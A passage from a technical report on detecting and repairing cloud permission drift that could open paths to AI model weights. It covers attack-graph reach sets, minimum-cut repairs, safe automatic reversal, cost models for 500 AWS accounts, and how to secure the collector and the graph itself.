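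Provider faults, as well as people, can cause drift. *RIVA* (2026) describes faults that create a resource with missing or incorrect settings and produce no error message. If such a fault left a denial out of the weights bucket's policy, the code would look right even though the deployed policy was wrong from the first day. The first comparison between the code and the live environment should therefore run straight after deployment.

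### Finding what nobody declared

The attack graph's collector already reads every principal it can, including those not declared in code. The pipeline can find unmanaged resources by removing from the snapshot everything that appears in any of the developer's state files or stacks. Some of what remains will be legitimate, such as the roles that AWS adds for its own services, so the team should begin with unmanaged principals in the reach set. In the example, the team would find "export-test" right away.

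Audit logs give a faster signal. If only the deployment service should change permissions, a change by any other caller was made outside the code. In Yang and colleagues' system, NSync, a language model uses these logs to work out what changed and update the code to match. They tested it on 372 changes they introduced into five real Terraform projects. NSync got 80% right on the first attempt and 97% within three attempts, while a general-purpose AI agent got 49% right on the first attempt.

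Updating the code to match a manual permission change can be the wrong response, even when the update is accurate. If an engineer makes change B by hand and NSync adds it to the code, the drift disappears but all 41 unapproved principals keep their path. Proposed updates should go through the path check like any other change.

### How common drift is

Staff at a major cloud provider told Yang and colleagues that engineers bypass code for reasons including repairing failures quickly, trying out performance settings and turning on extra logging while debugging. *CloudFix* (2025) describes a common workaround in which administrators allow every S3 action to avoid errors, then narrow the permission later. If the export role got that permission during a repair, it could read the weights unless another policy or the key blocked it.

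Most figures on how often drift occurs come from companies that sell products to address it. Firefly, which sells drift detection, surveyed "hundreds of infrastructure professionals" for *The State of IaC 2026* (2026). It reported that 48% of teams change production outside their code several times a week, a fifth have no process for detecting or fixing drift, and only 7% can fix it automatically within an hour. These figures are respondents' own estimates and cover every kind of setting, not just permissions.

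Datadog, which sells cloud monitoring, reported in 2024 that at least 38% of organisations using AWS had deployed workloads or taken sensitive actions by hand in a production console during a 14-day period. That supports Firefly's general picture, although a manual action doesn't always cause drift. No published dataset appears to show how often permissions in particular drift from code, or how often that drift opens a path to anything valuable.

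Teams that look for drift can get too many alerts. Bhagvanthakur (2026), in *Demo*, presents tfdrift, a free tool that sorts drift into four levels of severity and puts changes to IAM and key policies at the top. The test used a sandbox with 847 AWS resources and 62 deliberate changes, 8 of which affected security. Reporting only the top two levels cut the alerts from 62 to 17 and kept 7 of the 8 security changes. The paper gives this detection rate as 94%, but 7 out of 8 is 87.5%, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be as low as half.

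The scan failures in the same test may matter more. At first, 80% of the workspaces (separate sets of Terraform code) failed to scan because their settings files were missing, and 15% still failed after a fix. A drift report should list these failures, because an unscanned workspace produces no alerts, just like a workspace without drift.

Because tfdrift puts every edit to a role's policy at the top, it can't distinguish change B from permission to restart a test server. AWS's new-access check has the same limitation. The pipeline can rank drift better by recomputing the reach set and listing first any drift that adds unapproved principals to it.

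### Matching objects between two graphs

The pipeline compares the current graph with an earlier one to find what has changed. It must first match the objects in the two graphs, and names are unreliable for this because they can be reused. AWS's *Use user IDs in IAM policies for access control and automation* gives the example of John Doe, who leaves a company, which then deletes his user, "j.doe". Jane Doe later joins and gets the same user name, so old policies that refer to the name give her John's permissions.

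An approved list of names would have the same fault. If John had been one of the five researchers, Jane would appear to be approved to reach the weights. AWS also gives every user a unique ID that never changes, so the pipeline should match on that. It can then recognize a user who has been renamed and detect when a new user has been given an old name.

The graph should also identify roles by ID rather than by name. AWS re:Post's *Why is there an unknown principal format in my IAM resource-based policy?* explains that when someone saves a resource policy that names a role, AWS replaces the name with the role's ID, which stops a new role from inheriting the access of a deleted role with the same name. Suppose the weights bucket's policy names the training role, and somebody deletes and recreates the role. The policy still refers to the old role, so it doesn't grant the new one access, but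 a graph that matched names would keep the edge.

Deployment tools routinely recreate roles, and comparing only IDs would show each recreated role as one role lost and an unrelated one gained. The pipeline can match the two by name and account and label the role "recreated", but someone should still confirm that the recreation was approved.

### Comparing reach sets before paths

Even once the objects match, there can be far too many new paths to list. Suppose there are three layers of 10 roles. An engineer can assume any role in the first layer, each role can assume any role in the next layer, and every role in the last layer can read the weights. This graph has only 220 edges but 1,000 paths from the engineer to the weights. If 40 engineers have the same access, there are 40,000 paths, and another layer of 10 roles would make 400,000.

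The reach set stays small, at 70 principals in the three-layer case (30 roles and 40 engineers). The pipeline should therefore compare reach sets first, then print one short path for each group of new principals that depends on the same new edge.

Drift detection needs to compare today's reach set, the identities that can currently reach the weights, with both yesterday's set and the approved list. The comparison with yesterday's set shows what changed and roughly when. But if the team ignores an alert about a new path, tomorrow's comparison won't flag the path again, because it was already there today. The comparison with the approved list keeps flagging the path until somebody closes or approves it.

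In the running example, suppose yesterday's graph included only change A and today's also includes change B. The reach set has grown from 7 principals to 48. All 41 new principals depend on the edge from the deployment role to the export job, so the report needs to show only one path: engineer, deployment role, export job, export role, weights bucket.

### Finding the smallest repair

Four repairs look possible.

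| Edges to remove | Number | Reach set afterwards | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment role to export job (change B) | 1 | 7 | Engineers can't ship fixes to the job |
| Export job to export role | 1 | 7 | The job loses its permissions |
| Export role to bucket (change A) | 1 | 6 | The job can't read the weights |
| Each engineer to deployment role | 40 | 8 | Engineers can't release any software |

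The last repair also leaves the deployment role in the reach set without approval. Each of the other three removes every unapproved principal by cutting a single edge, but only the first keeps the approved export job working. Withdrawing change B is therefore the smallest repair that restores the approved state.

A program can find this answer by calculating a *minimum cut*, the cheapest set of edges whose removal separates one part of a graph from another. If $c(e)$ is the cost of removing edge $e$, and $V$ is the approved list as before, the program looks for the set of edges $F$ that minimises

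$$\sum_{e \in F} c(e) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R(G - F) \setminus V = \varnothing$$

The program connects an artificial starting node to all the unapproved principals and separates that node from the weights. Removing an edge on an approved path carries an infinite penalty, so the program never does it. In the example, this protects the edges from the job to the export role and from the export role to the bucket, which leaves only change B. Standard algorithms solve this efficiently.

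This works only if the team has approved specific paths. If it has approved only principals, the program must find a cut that leaves each of them *some* path to the weights, which can be much harder. Duan and Xu (2013), in *On the Connectivity Preserving Minimum Cut Problem*, studied cuts that separate a node from a target but keep that node connected to a partner. They proved that when the cut removes nodes, no fast method can reliably get even close to the smallest cut, under standard assumptions. They left the edge-removal version open for general graphs. Their graphs are undirected, unlike attack graphs, so the result suggests that the problem is hard here but doesn't prove it. The team can avoid the problem by recording the specific paths it approves.

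The set of edges rated easiest to remove may also not be the one that requires the smallest edit. Removing a single edge might mean rewriting a policy that 500 roles share. The ratings should reflect this, and the path check should test the proposed edit before anyone applies it.

*Fixing Privilege Escalations in Cloud Access Control*, by Hu, Wang and colleagues, works with permissions and group memberships instead of edges. In its example, an attacker controls user B, whose group has two dangerous permissions. Taking both permissions from the group stops the attack, but user A, who is not involved, also loses one. The better repair removes user B from the group and gives back the one harmless permission that B would otherwise lose.

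The repair tool IAMPERE treats repair as a problem with one firm requirement, that the attacker can't get the target permission, and many preferences for leaving the configuration unchanged. A neural network suggests a fairly small repair, and a solver then looks for the smallest one within it. On 1,000 generated AWS configurations, IAMPERE repaired 57.6% within 10 minutes each, compared with 21.6% for an earlier tool, IAM-Deescalate. IAMPERE also repaired two real configurations within its two-hour limit, while IAM-Deescalate repaired neither. More than 40% of the generated configurations remained unrepaired after 10 minutes, so a team needs a fallback, such as temporarily blocking the unapproved principals.

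### Who should get the alert

HashiCorp recommends notifying the administrators of the affected workspace and letting the application team decide how to resolve the drift. This works for most drift, but a path to the weights often runs through systems owned by several teams. After changes A and B, the team that owns the deployment role may not know that the export job handles weights, and the team that owns the job may not know who can replace its code.

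The alert should go to both teams and to whoever is responsible for the weights, who should make the final decision. It should include the unapproved principals, one path, the change that completed it, the person or program that made the change, and the proposed repair. The security team should get a copy directly, because an intruder may be using the account of the person who would otherwise receive the alert.

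### When automatic reversal is safe

A program can respond faster than a person, but always redeploying the code isn't safe because infrastructure-as-code tools overwrite manual changes, including good ones. If an engineer undoes change B by hand and nobody updates the code, the next deployment may reapply it.

CloudFormation can warn the team before a deployment restores change B. AWS's *Using drift-aware change sets* describes a preview that reads the live resources as well as the templates, so it would show that the deployment restores B. An ordinary preview only compares the new template with the previous one, and it shows no difference because both include B. For some resource types, including the policies on S3 Express buckets, the drift-aware preview also falls back to comparing templates.

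Reversing drift can also break a training run. Suppose the platform team's stack defines the training role, and the storage team's stack attaches the policy that lets the role save checkpoints. AWS warns that a drift-aware deployment can treat a policy from another stack as drift and remove it. The run's next save would then fail. If that failure crashed a run that saves every six hours, the run would lose six hours of work, or 60,000 processor-hours on a cluster of 10,000 processors.

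Even a brief interruption can do damage. In the forum post *Terraform breaking iam role by removing and then re-adding policies*, a user describes having to run Terraform twice because the first run removed a role's policies and the second restored them. A job that needed those permissions between the two runs would have failed.

Automatic reversal can also undo an emergency fix. For example, an on-call engineer might grant a permission to repair a failed job, the program might remove it a few minutes later, and the engineer might then grant it again. The program should check the list of emergency exceptions before it acts, and if it has already reversed the same change, it should alert a person.

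A sensible rule is to reverse a change automatically only if doing so takes access away, leaves every approved path intact and doesn't conflict with an exception. Reversing change B meets these conditions if nobody has an exception, because the export job keeps running with the code it has. Reversing change A doesn't, because the job would lose access it is supposed to have. If nobody recognises a role, such as "export-test", it is better to deny it access to the weights than to delete it, because the team can easily undo the denial and can still investigate the role.

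Closing the path may not end the intrusion. If an attacker used an engineer's stolen account to replace the export job's code while B was in force, the new code still runs as the export role after the team withdraws B. The team has to check the code and restore the approved version.

### Keeping evidence of brief paths

A path may open and close between two scans, or close automatically before anyone looks at it. To investigate it later, the team needs to know when each edge existed. The pipeline can store a start time $s_i$ and an end time $t_i$ for every edge. A path was open only while all its edges existed together:

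$$\max_i s_i \le t < \min_i t_i$$

Suppose change A went live at 10:20 and stayed in place, while change B went live at 10:21 and the team withdrew it at 10:34. The path was open for 13 minutes, plus however long the provider took to apply the withdrawal. The team can search the logs for anyone who assumed the deployment role or replaced the job's code during that time. If somebody replaced the code, the team has to search for suspicious reads by the export role up to the time it restored the approved version.

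Scans give less exact times for changes. If an edge is missing at 02:00 on Monday and present at 02:00 on Tuesday, it could have appeared at any time in between. The pipeline should store the earliest and latest possible times for each change, and treat two edges as a possible path if the longest periods in which they could have existed overlap.

NSync filters out resources that somebody creates and then deletes, because they don't belong in the code. For an investigator, though, a role that existed for 10 minutes and could read the weights may be the most important entry in the log. The pipeline should therefore store the original events where the engineers under investigation can't edit them.

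It should also save the policies, the event that triggered the alert and the names of the principals before it reverses anything. Once someone deletes a role, a policy that named it may show only an ID beginning with "AROA". Without a table matching IDs to names, an investigator may not be able to tell whose access it was.

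## What the pipeline costs and the risks it adds

The pipeline might cost an organisation with 500 accounts $43,000 to $48,000 a month to run, with staff time making up roughly 50% to 60% of that. It also creates new targets, because an intruder could learn a lot from an identity that can read every account's permissions or a file that lists every path to the weights.

### What the providers charge for

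This estimate assumes that requests to read permissions are free, but logging them may cost money. As of 15 July 2026, AWS delivers one copy of a customer's management events (records of requests to view or change resources) for free and charges $2.00 per 100,000 events for each additional copy. The collector's requests are recorded as management events, so if a full scan makes 50,000 requests and the company pays for a second copy, each scan adds $1 to the bill.

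AWS Config charges for each record. On 2 August 2026, the price was $0.003 with continuous recording and $0.012 with daily recording, according to AWS. Daily recording is therefore cheaper only for a resource that changes more than four times a day. Most roles probably change less often than that, so continuous recording is cheaper and faster for them.

Recording changes to short-lived workloads can cost more than running them. cloudonaut's *How to reduce your AWS Config bill for volatile workloads* describes containers that cost $0.0008 to run for a minute, while recording four changes cost $0.012, or 15 times as much. Switching to daily recording saved about $90 a month. A developer could keep continuous recording for roles, policies and keys, and track short-lived workloads through change events.

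Config can also bill for the same role several times. One new role can produce five records in an account that operates in five regions, according to AWS's advice on Control Tower, a service for setting up accounts. Newer versions of Control Tower record roles in only one region.

Delivering change events costs almost nothing. On 11 August 2026, AWS's *Amazon EventBridge* listed no charge for receiving management events and $1.00 per million for delivering them to a service in another account. At 1,000 permission changes a day, delivery would cost about 3 cents a month.

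AWS prices each type of IAM Access Analyzer check separately. Searching for access from outside the organisation is free, but searching for unused roles and permissions costs $0.20 a month for each role or user, according to AWS's *Monitoring and optimizing the cost of the unused access analyzer*. A customer who deletes the analyser and creates it again pays twice. For access from inside the organisation, AWS charges by the number of resources monitored, and the customer needs an analyser in every region that holds them, according to AWS's *Create an IAM Access Analyzer internal access analyzer*. AWS also charges for each custom policy check, at $0.0020 per call according to ConductorOne, which sells access management software.

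### A cost model for 500 accounts

The monthly cost $C$ is

$$C = FR + D(E + K) + NU + G + w(s + Dbt)$$

The table defines each term and marks the assumptions. Its estimate of the number of roles and users is based on an AWS pricing example in which five accounts have 850 roles and users in total, or 170 per account, scaled up.

| Input | Meaning | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| $F$ | Full rebuilds a month | 30, 720 or 4.3 | Daily, hourly or weekly |
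| $R$ | Cost of one full rebuild | $7.78 | Assumes 3.25 machine-hours at $2, $1.00 of log charges and $0.28 to store 1 GB for a year |
| $D$ | Permission changes a month | 30,000 | Assumption |
| $E$ | Following one change by event | $0.009 | AWS prices; assumes three Config records per change |
| $K$ | Policy checks on one change | $0.012 | ConductorOne's price; assumes six checks |
| $N$ | Roles and users | 85,000 | Assumption, from AWS's example |
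| $U$ | Unused-access analysis of one role or user | $0.20 | AWS price |
| $G$ | Graph database | $1,440 | Assumes one machine at $2 an hour |
| $w$ | An hour of staff time | $100 | Assumption |
| $s$ | Hours of upkeep a month | 40, or 80 with events | Assumption |
| $b$ | Share of changes blocked in error | 2% | Assumption |
| $t$ | Hours to clear a wrong block | 1/3 | Assumption |

The 3.25 machine-hours are the three-hour scan assumed earlier plus AWSHound's 15 minutes of processing. $E$ applies only to the event-based design. In that design, the machine running the graph database also processes the changes, since partial updates need little computing time.

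| Monthly cost | Daily snapshots | Hourly snapshots | Events and a weekly rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rebuilds | $233 | $5,599 | $33 |
| Following changes by event | $0 | $0 | $270 |
| Policy checks | $360 | $360 | $360 |
| Unused-access analysis | $17,000 | $17,000 | $17,000 |
| Graph database | $1,440 | $1,440 | $1,440 |
| Upkeep | $4,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 |
| Clearing wrong blocks | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
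| **Total** | **$43,033** | **$48,399** | **$47,103** |

The event design costs about 9% more than daily snapshots, almost entirely because of the extra upkeep. It cuts the average lag from nearly 14 hours to about 8 minutes, if events take 3 minutes to reach the graph and 1 in 1,000 is lost.

More than half of those 8 minutes come from the lost events, which wait an average of three and a half days for the weekly rebuild. Rebuilding daily would cut the average lag to under 4 minutes and the longest wait from a week to a day, which is worth the extra $200 a month for a developer with weights to protect.

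The cost model excludes building the pipeline, commercial software and the time staff spend on real alerts. It also excludes AWS's internal access analysis, which doesn't support an organisation this large.

### Which inputs dominate

This table shows how the event design's total would change if one input changed.

| Change to one input | Effect on the monthly total |
|---|---|
| Every account has 1,000 roles and users instead of 170 | +$83,000 |
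| AWS analyses unused access in only 20 accounts | −$16,320 |
| The share of changes blocked in error falls from 2% to 1% | −$10,000 |
| Machines cost twice as much | +$1,468 |
| Config records every change in five regions | +$1,080 |
| Full rebuilds are daily | +$200 |
| Event delivery costs 100 times as much | +$3 |

The number of roles has the widest range. AWS allows 1,000 roles per account by default, but customers can request more. AWS raised the maximum from 5,000 to 10,000 in May 2026 (AWS, 2026). If all 500 accounts were at the new maximum, analysing unused access would cost $1 million a month.

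But the attack graph doesn't need this analysis, and without it the three totals fall to about $26,000, $31,000 and $30,000. The analysis helps the team find roles to delete, which can shrink the reach set. A team could also limit the analysis to the accounts nearest the weights.

AWS also suggests using tags to exclude some roles from the analysis. Anyone who can edit those tags could then hide an unused role, so the team should restrict who can set them and should never use them to leave roles out of the attack graph.

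### The cost of wrong blocks

If the checks wrongly block 2% of 1,000 daily changes, that is 20 changes a day. At 20 minutes each, staff lose 400 minutes a day, or most of one person's working day. At a 5% error rate, they would lose 1,000 minutes a day, the equivalent of two full-time people.

The 2% is an illustration, because nobody seems to have published a measured rate. The cost also depends on what work a wrong block delays. If one left a cluster of 10,000 processors idle for 20 minutes, it would waste about 3,300 processor-hours. At an assumed $2 each, that would cost about $6,700, a third of the model's allowance for clearing a month's wrong blocks.

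Wrong blocks also make staff more likely to dismiss correct ones. If the checks also catch one change a day that does open a path to the weights, staff see 21 blocks a day, 20 of them mistaken. After a few weeks, they may approve all 21 without reading them.

The team should be careful about which checks can block a change. AWS's new-access check, for example, fails every policy that adds a permission. If 300 of 1,000 daily changes added permissions, and each took 20 minutes to clear, staff would spend 100 hours a day clearing them. It is better to have that check leave a comment for the reviewer, and to block a change only if it fails the path check or lets a new principal read the weights.

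Recording why each wrong block happened also helps. If most come from values that Terraform doesn't know until deployment, a permissions boundary on new roles might prevent many of them at once. If most involve paths that no longer exist, the graph is probably stale.

### Where frequent polling stops being possible

In the model, hourly snapshots cost about $5,400 a month more than daily ones, and a provider's request limits may prevent them. A scan and rebuild that take 3.25 hours can run every hour only if at least four machines share the work, and together those machines send requests much faster than one would.

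AWS's *How to monitor and query IAM resources at scale* describes an invented company with 1,000 accounts, where a security engineer writes a program that reads the permissions in every account. The program works well in tests on a few accounts. When the engineer runs it on all the accounts in parallel every hour, many requests fail with the error "Rate exceeded", and other security teams start getting the same error.

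The other teams suffer because AWS applies several limits at once. One covers all requests from roles assumed from a particular account, in this case the central security account. The service that issues credentials has its own limit, normally 600 requests a second for each account and region, so 500 accounts wouldn't exceed it. The limits on IAM are more likely to be a problem.

AWS recommends reading accounts one at a time and spreading the work over the day. For 500 accounts, that means about 21 an hour. A collector that keeps hitting the limit should wait at least a second before it tries again. Its programmers shouldn't add their own retries to those already in AWS's software, because the combined retries can make the problem worse.

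Spreading the scan over a day keeps costs low and limits disruption to other teams, but it makes the mixed-up snapshots described earlier more likely, because the collector may read two roles on the same path almost 24 hours apart. One compromise is to read the 20 or so accounts nearest the weights together every hour and spread the rest over the day. At the model's rate of about 22 seconds per account, reading those 20 would take about 7 minutes.

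Google Cloud publishes exact limits, so we can calculate how often a collector could check an organisation with 500 projects, which are roughly Google's equivalent of accounts. The table uses the default limits.

| What the collector requests | Limit | Shortest time to cover 500 projects |
|---|---|---|
| One access analysis per project, without Google's paid security tier | 20 a day for the organisation | 25 days |
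| One access analysis per project, with that tier | 1,000 a day for the project that sends the requests | 12 hours |
| One inventory export per project | 6,000 a day for the project that sends the requests | 2 hours |
| A list of each project's assets, assuming 10 requests per project | 100 a minute for the project that sends the requests | 50 minutes |

Without the paid tier, checking each project in turn would take most of a month. A team with a single weights bucket could instead use its 20 daily queries to check who can read that bucket, once every 72 minutes. With five weight stores, it could check each one every six hours.

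The collector could list assets faster by sending requests from several projects, but the whole organisation shares a limit of 650,000 listing requests a day. At 5,000 requests per round, that allows 130 rounds a day, or one every 11 minutes, if no other tool in the organisation lists assets. Even then, the collector might keep fetching the same outdated data, because Google's inventory of permission policies can be up to about 36 hours behind. A developer who wants to know about changes within minutes needs change events.

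Some systems, such as the cloud database service Snowflake, also charge for the computing time that a scan's queries use. Veza therefore reads Snowflake only every six hours by default, and says that a longer interval lowers the cost roughly in proportion.

### Protecting the collector

The collector has to read the permissions in every account, so an intruder who controls it can learn which identities have access to what across the whole organisation. The collector shouldn't be able to do anything except read those permissions.

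AWSHound can run with credentials that permit more than reading, although SpecterOps says the program itself only reads data. In SpecterOps' example of scanning a whole organisation, AWSHound assumes the OrganizationAccountAccessRole in each account. AWS creates this role with full administrator permissions when a company opens an account through its organisation. Anyone who took over a collector with access to that role could change or copy almost anything in those accounts.

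Suppose four security engineers can edit the collector's code, and changes A and B haven't happened. If the collector uses an administrator role in the account that holds the weights, the reach set grows from 6 to 12 because it now includes the administrator role, the collector's own role and the four engineers. If the collector uses a role that can read only policies and settings, the reach set stays at 6.

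A developer should give AWSHound a dedicated role built from the list of required permissions that SpecterOps publishes. A general read-only policy isn't a safe substitute, since AWS's ReadOnlyAccess policy, for example, also lets its holder read files in S3. A customer's own encryption key would still protect the main copy of the weights, but the collector could read any forgotten copy with default encryption. The weights buckets should also explicitly deny the collector permission to read files.

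AWSHound normally starts from the organisation's management account, which is a poor place to run a program because service control policies don't apply there. It is safer to run the collector in a separate security account that few people can access, and let it assume a management-account role that can only list accounts and read organisation-wide limits.

The collector's credentials should also expire quickly. To avoid rate limits, AWS suggests reusing temporary credentials and making them last longer, and some roles allow sessions of up to 12 hours. But longer sessions also give an attacker more time to use stolen credentials. The collector in the model spends about 22 seconds in each account, so a 15-minute session is long enough for it to use the same credentials for every request there.

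An intruder may also want to stop the collector to keep a new path out of the graph. The team needs an alert when a snapshot is late, when a scan reads fewer accounts than the previous one, or when rate limits stop it from finishing. Event delivery needs a different test, because an hour without events could mean that nothing changed or that the connection broke. A small program could edit the description of a harmless test role every 15 minutes and send an alert if the edit doesn't reach the graph. Both kinds of alert should run in another account, where someone who controls the pipeline can't turn them off.

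### Protecting the graph

The finished graph is more useful to a thief than the policies it came from, because it already shows which permissions lead to the weights. The team should encrypt the graph with a dedicated key, allow only a few people to search it and log every search. An engineer whose change fails the path check should see only the path that the change would have opened.

Even then, someone could propose one change after another, with no intention of deploying them, and learn a little about the graph from each result. The pipeline should therefore alert the security team when a person's changes repeatedly fail, and it could leave out the names of resources that person can't already see.

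Old graphs need the same protection as the current one, because most permissions stay the same for months. The hourly design keeps 8,640 snapshots over a year of twelve 30-day months. The raw data, the finished graph file and the database backups may all be in different places. If an engineer downloads a copy to investigate an alert, the team should make sure it gets deleted afterwards.

Permission to edit the graph is more dangerous than permission to read it. Suppose change B is in force, and an insider deletes the edge from the deployment role to the export job. If somebody then proposes change A, the path check finds no route from the engineers to the export role and approves the change, even though it opens a path for all 40 of them. The insider could get the same result by adding the engineers to the approved list or removing the bucket from the list of weight stores.

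Only the evaluator should be able to write to the graph, and changes to either list should need two people. A full rebuild from a new snapshot would restore the deleted edge, and comparing the new graph with the old one would reveal the deletion, which is another reason to rebuild every day. The rebuild wouldn't repair the lists, so the team should keep the lists' history where nobody can rewrite it.

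### The deployment identity and the pipeline's own nodes

SpecterOps points out that if a CloudFormation stack deploys with a privileged role, anyone who can update the stack effectively holds that role. Suppose such a role can edit both the weights bucket's policy and the key's policy, and eight platform engineers can update its stack. With neither change A nor change B in force, the reach set contains 15 principals: the original 6, the role and the eight engineers. The nine additional principals might not appear in any list of people with access to the weights.

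The program that automatically reverses dangerous changes has a similar problem. AWS doesn't have separate permissions for adding access to a policy and removing it, so a program that can edit the export role's policy to close a path could also open one. It is safer to let the program attach only one particular policy, which denies access to the weights. An intruder who took over the program could then interrupt work but couldn't obtain the weights that way.

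Each part of the pipeline should therefore have its own identity, with only the permissions it needs.

| Identity | What it needs to do | What it shouldn't be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Collector | Read policies and settings in every account | Read files, decrypt data or change anything |
| Evaluator | Read snapshots and write the graph | Enter the accounts in the graph |
| Path check | Read the graph and report a result | Edit the graph or the approved list |
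| Reversal program | Attach a policy that denies access | Edit or remove any other policy |
| Deployment service | Apply plans that have passed the checks | Change the pipeline's own roles or code |

All of these identities belong in the graph, along with the people who can change their code or settings. The collector therefore has to scan the security account too, which a team might overlook if it thinks of that account as a place to monitor from. If somebody later gives the collector a broader role to fix a failed scan, the four engineers who can edit its code will appear in the reach set.
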